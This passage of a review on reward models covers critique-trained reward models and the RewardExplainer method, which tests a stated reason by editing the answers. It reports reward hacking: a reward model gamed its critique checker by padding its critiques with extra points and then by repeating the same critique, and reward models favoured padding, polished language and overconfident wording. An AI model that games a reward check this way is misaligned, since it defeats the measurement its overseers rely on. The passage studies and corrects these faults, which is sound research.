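Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs have human critiques. A second model learns from these pairs to predict the extra reward for the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues keep updating the second model during training, because a frozen version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

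The extra reward raised the 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.

The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, one with this reward model and one with a reward model trained only on verdicts. They ran GRPO for 100 steps, turning the pairwise verdicts into scores through a knockout tournament. Four language models, with no human judges, compared the resulting policies on Arena-Hard. On average, they preferred the policy trained with the critique-trained reward model in 52.3% of cases and the other policy in 39.4%, with the rest tied. The lead ranged from 5.5 to 23.3 percentage points across judges. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

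Critique training also made the reward model better at selecting answers. When the verdict-only model chose one of eight programs, accuracy on the coding test HumanEval+ was 75.0%, slightly below the 77.1% for a single program. When the critique-trained model chose, accuracy was 86.0%. Its advantage over the verdict-only model was much smaller on a mathematics test, where it scored 67.6% against 66.0%.

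Once critiques earn a reward, the reward model can learn to exploit the check. When the team scored critiques by recall alone, the model wrote far too many points in order to match more of the human ones. With F1, it eventually began repeating the same critique, much as the explanation generator trained on BERTScore repeated "user enjoys". The team then told the checker to give repeated points a score of zero.

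### Testing a reason by editing the answers

A match between a reward model's critique and a human's doesn't prove that the model's preference depends on the stated reason. The critique could mention empathy while the preference depends on bullet points. A more direct test is to change the answer and see whether the model's preference changes.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, apply this idea to ordinary reward models, which give no reasons. A separate language model, the explainer, reads two answers and proposes reasons why one scored higher. Another language model then makes two edits for each reason:

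- ADD introduces or strengthens the feature in the lower-scoring answer. The edit succeeds if the score rises.
- REMOVE takes out or weakens the feature in the higher-scoring answer. The edit succeeds if the score falls.

A reason passes only if both edits succeed. He and colleagues first train the explainer on reasons written by GPT-4o. They then test reasons the explainer proposes and use DPO to make it prefer those that pass to those that fail.

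In one example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed reason for preferring the better answer is that it replies directly before adding context. The ADD edit puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scoring answer, raising its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The REMOVE edit moves the direct reply to the end of the higher-scoring answer, lowering its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The reason passes, but the ADD edit also makes a confused answer clearer and more correct, so directness may not explain the whole increase.

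Two language models rated the editing model's edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing the intended feature and little else. But a reason passes each test if the edit moves the score in the right direction, however slightly. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of reasons would pass both tests.

| Source of the reasons | Passed both edits | Matched the higher-scoring answer |
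|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of features | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Explainer after DPO | 38–48% | 82–92% |

The ranges cover three reward models and, for the explainer, three base models. In the last column, a language model sees one proposed reason and both answers, and picks the answer that better fits the reason. The explainer's reasons usually describe a real difference between the answers, but more than half fail the editing test. The reward model therefore often doesn't respond in both directions to a difference that plausibly explains why one answer won.

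The improvement from training was consistent across random seeds. For one reward model, He and colleagues trained the explainer with three seeds, and on average 43.8% of its reasons passed, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The trained explainer beat GPT-4o by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and each difference was statistically significant.

He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for faults in the reward models. When a reward model disagreed with people, they kept the reasons that passed both edits. For one reward model, these included padding, polished language and overconfident wording. They then added each fault to worse answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, the three models' scores rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, from 70.2% to 78.7% and from 76.9% to 78.0%. Training on the same amount of ordinary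 preference data produced 60% to 71% of each gain, so the discovered faults account for less than half of it. He and colleagues didn't train policies with the corrected reward models.
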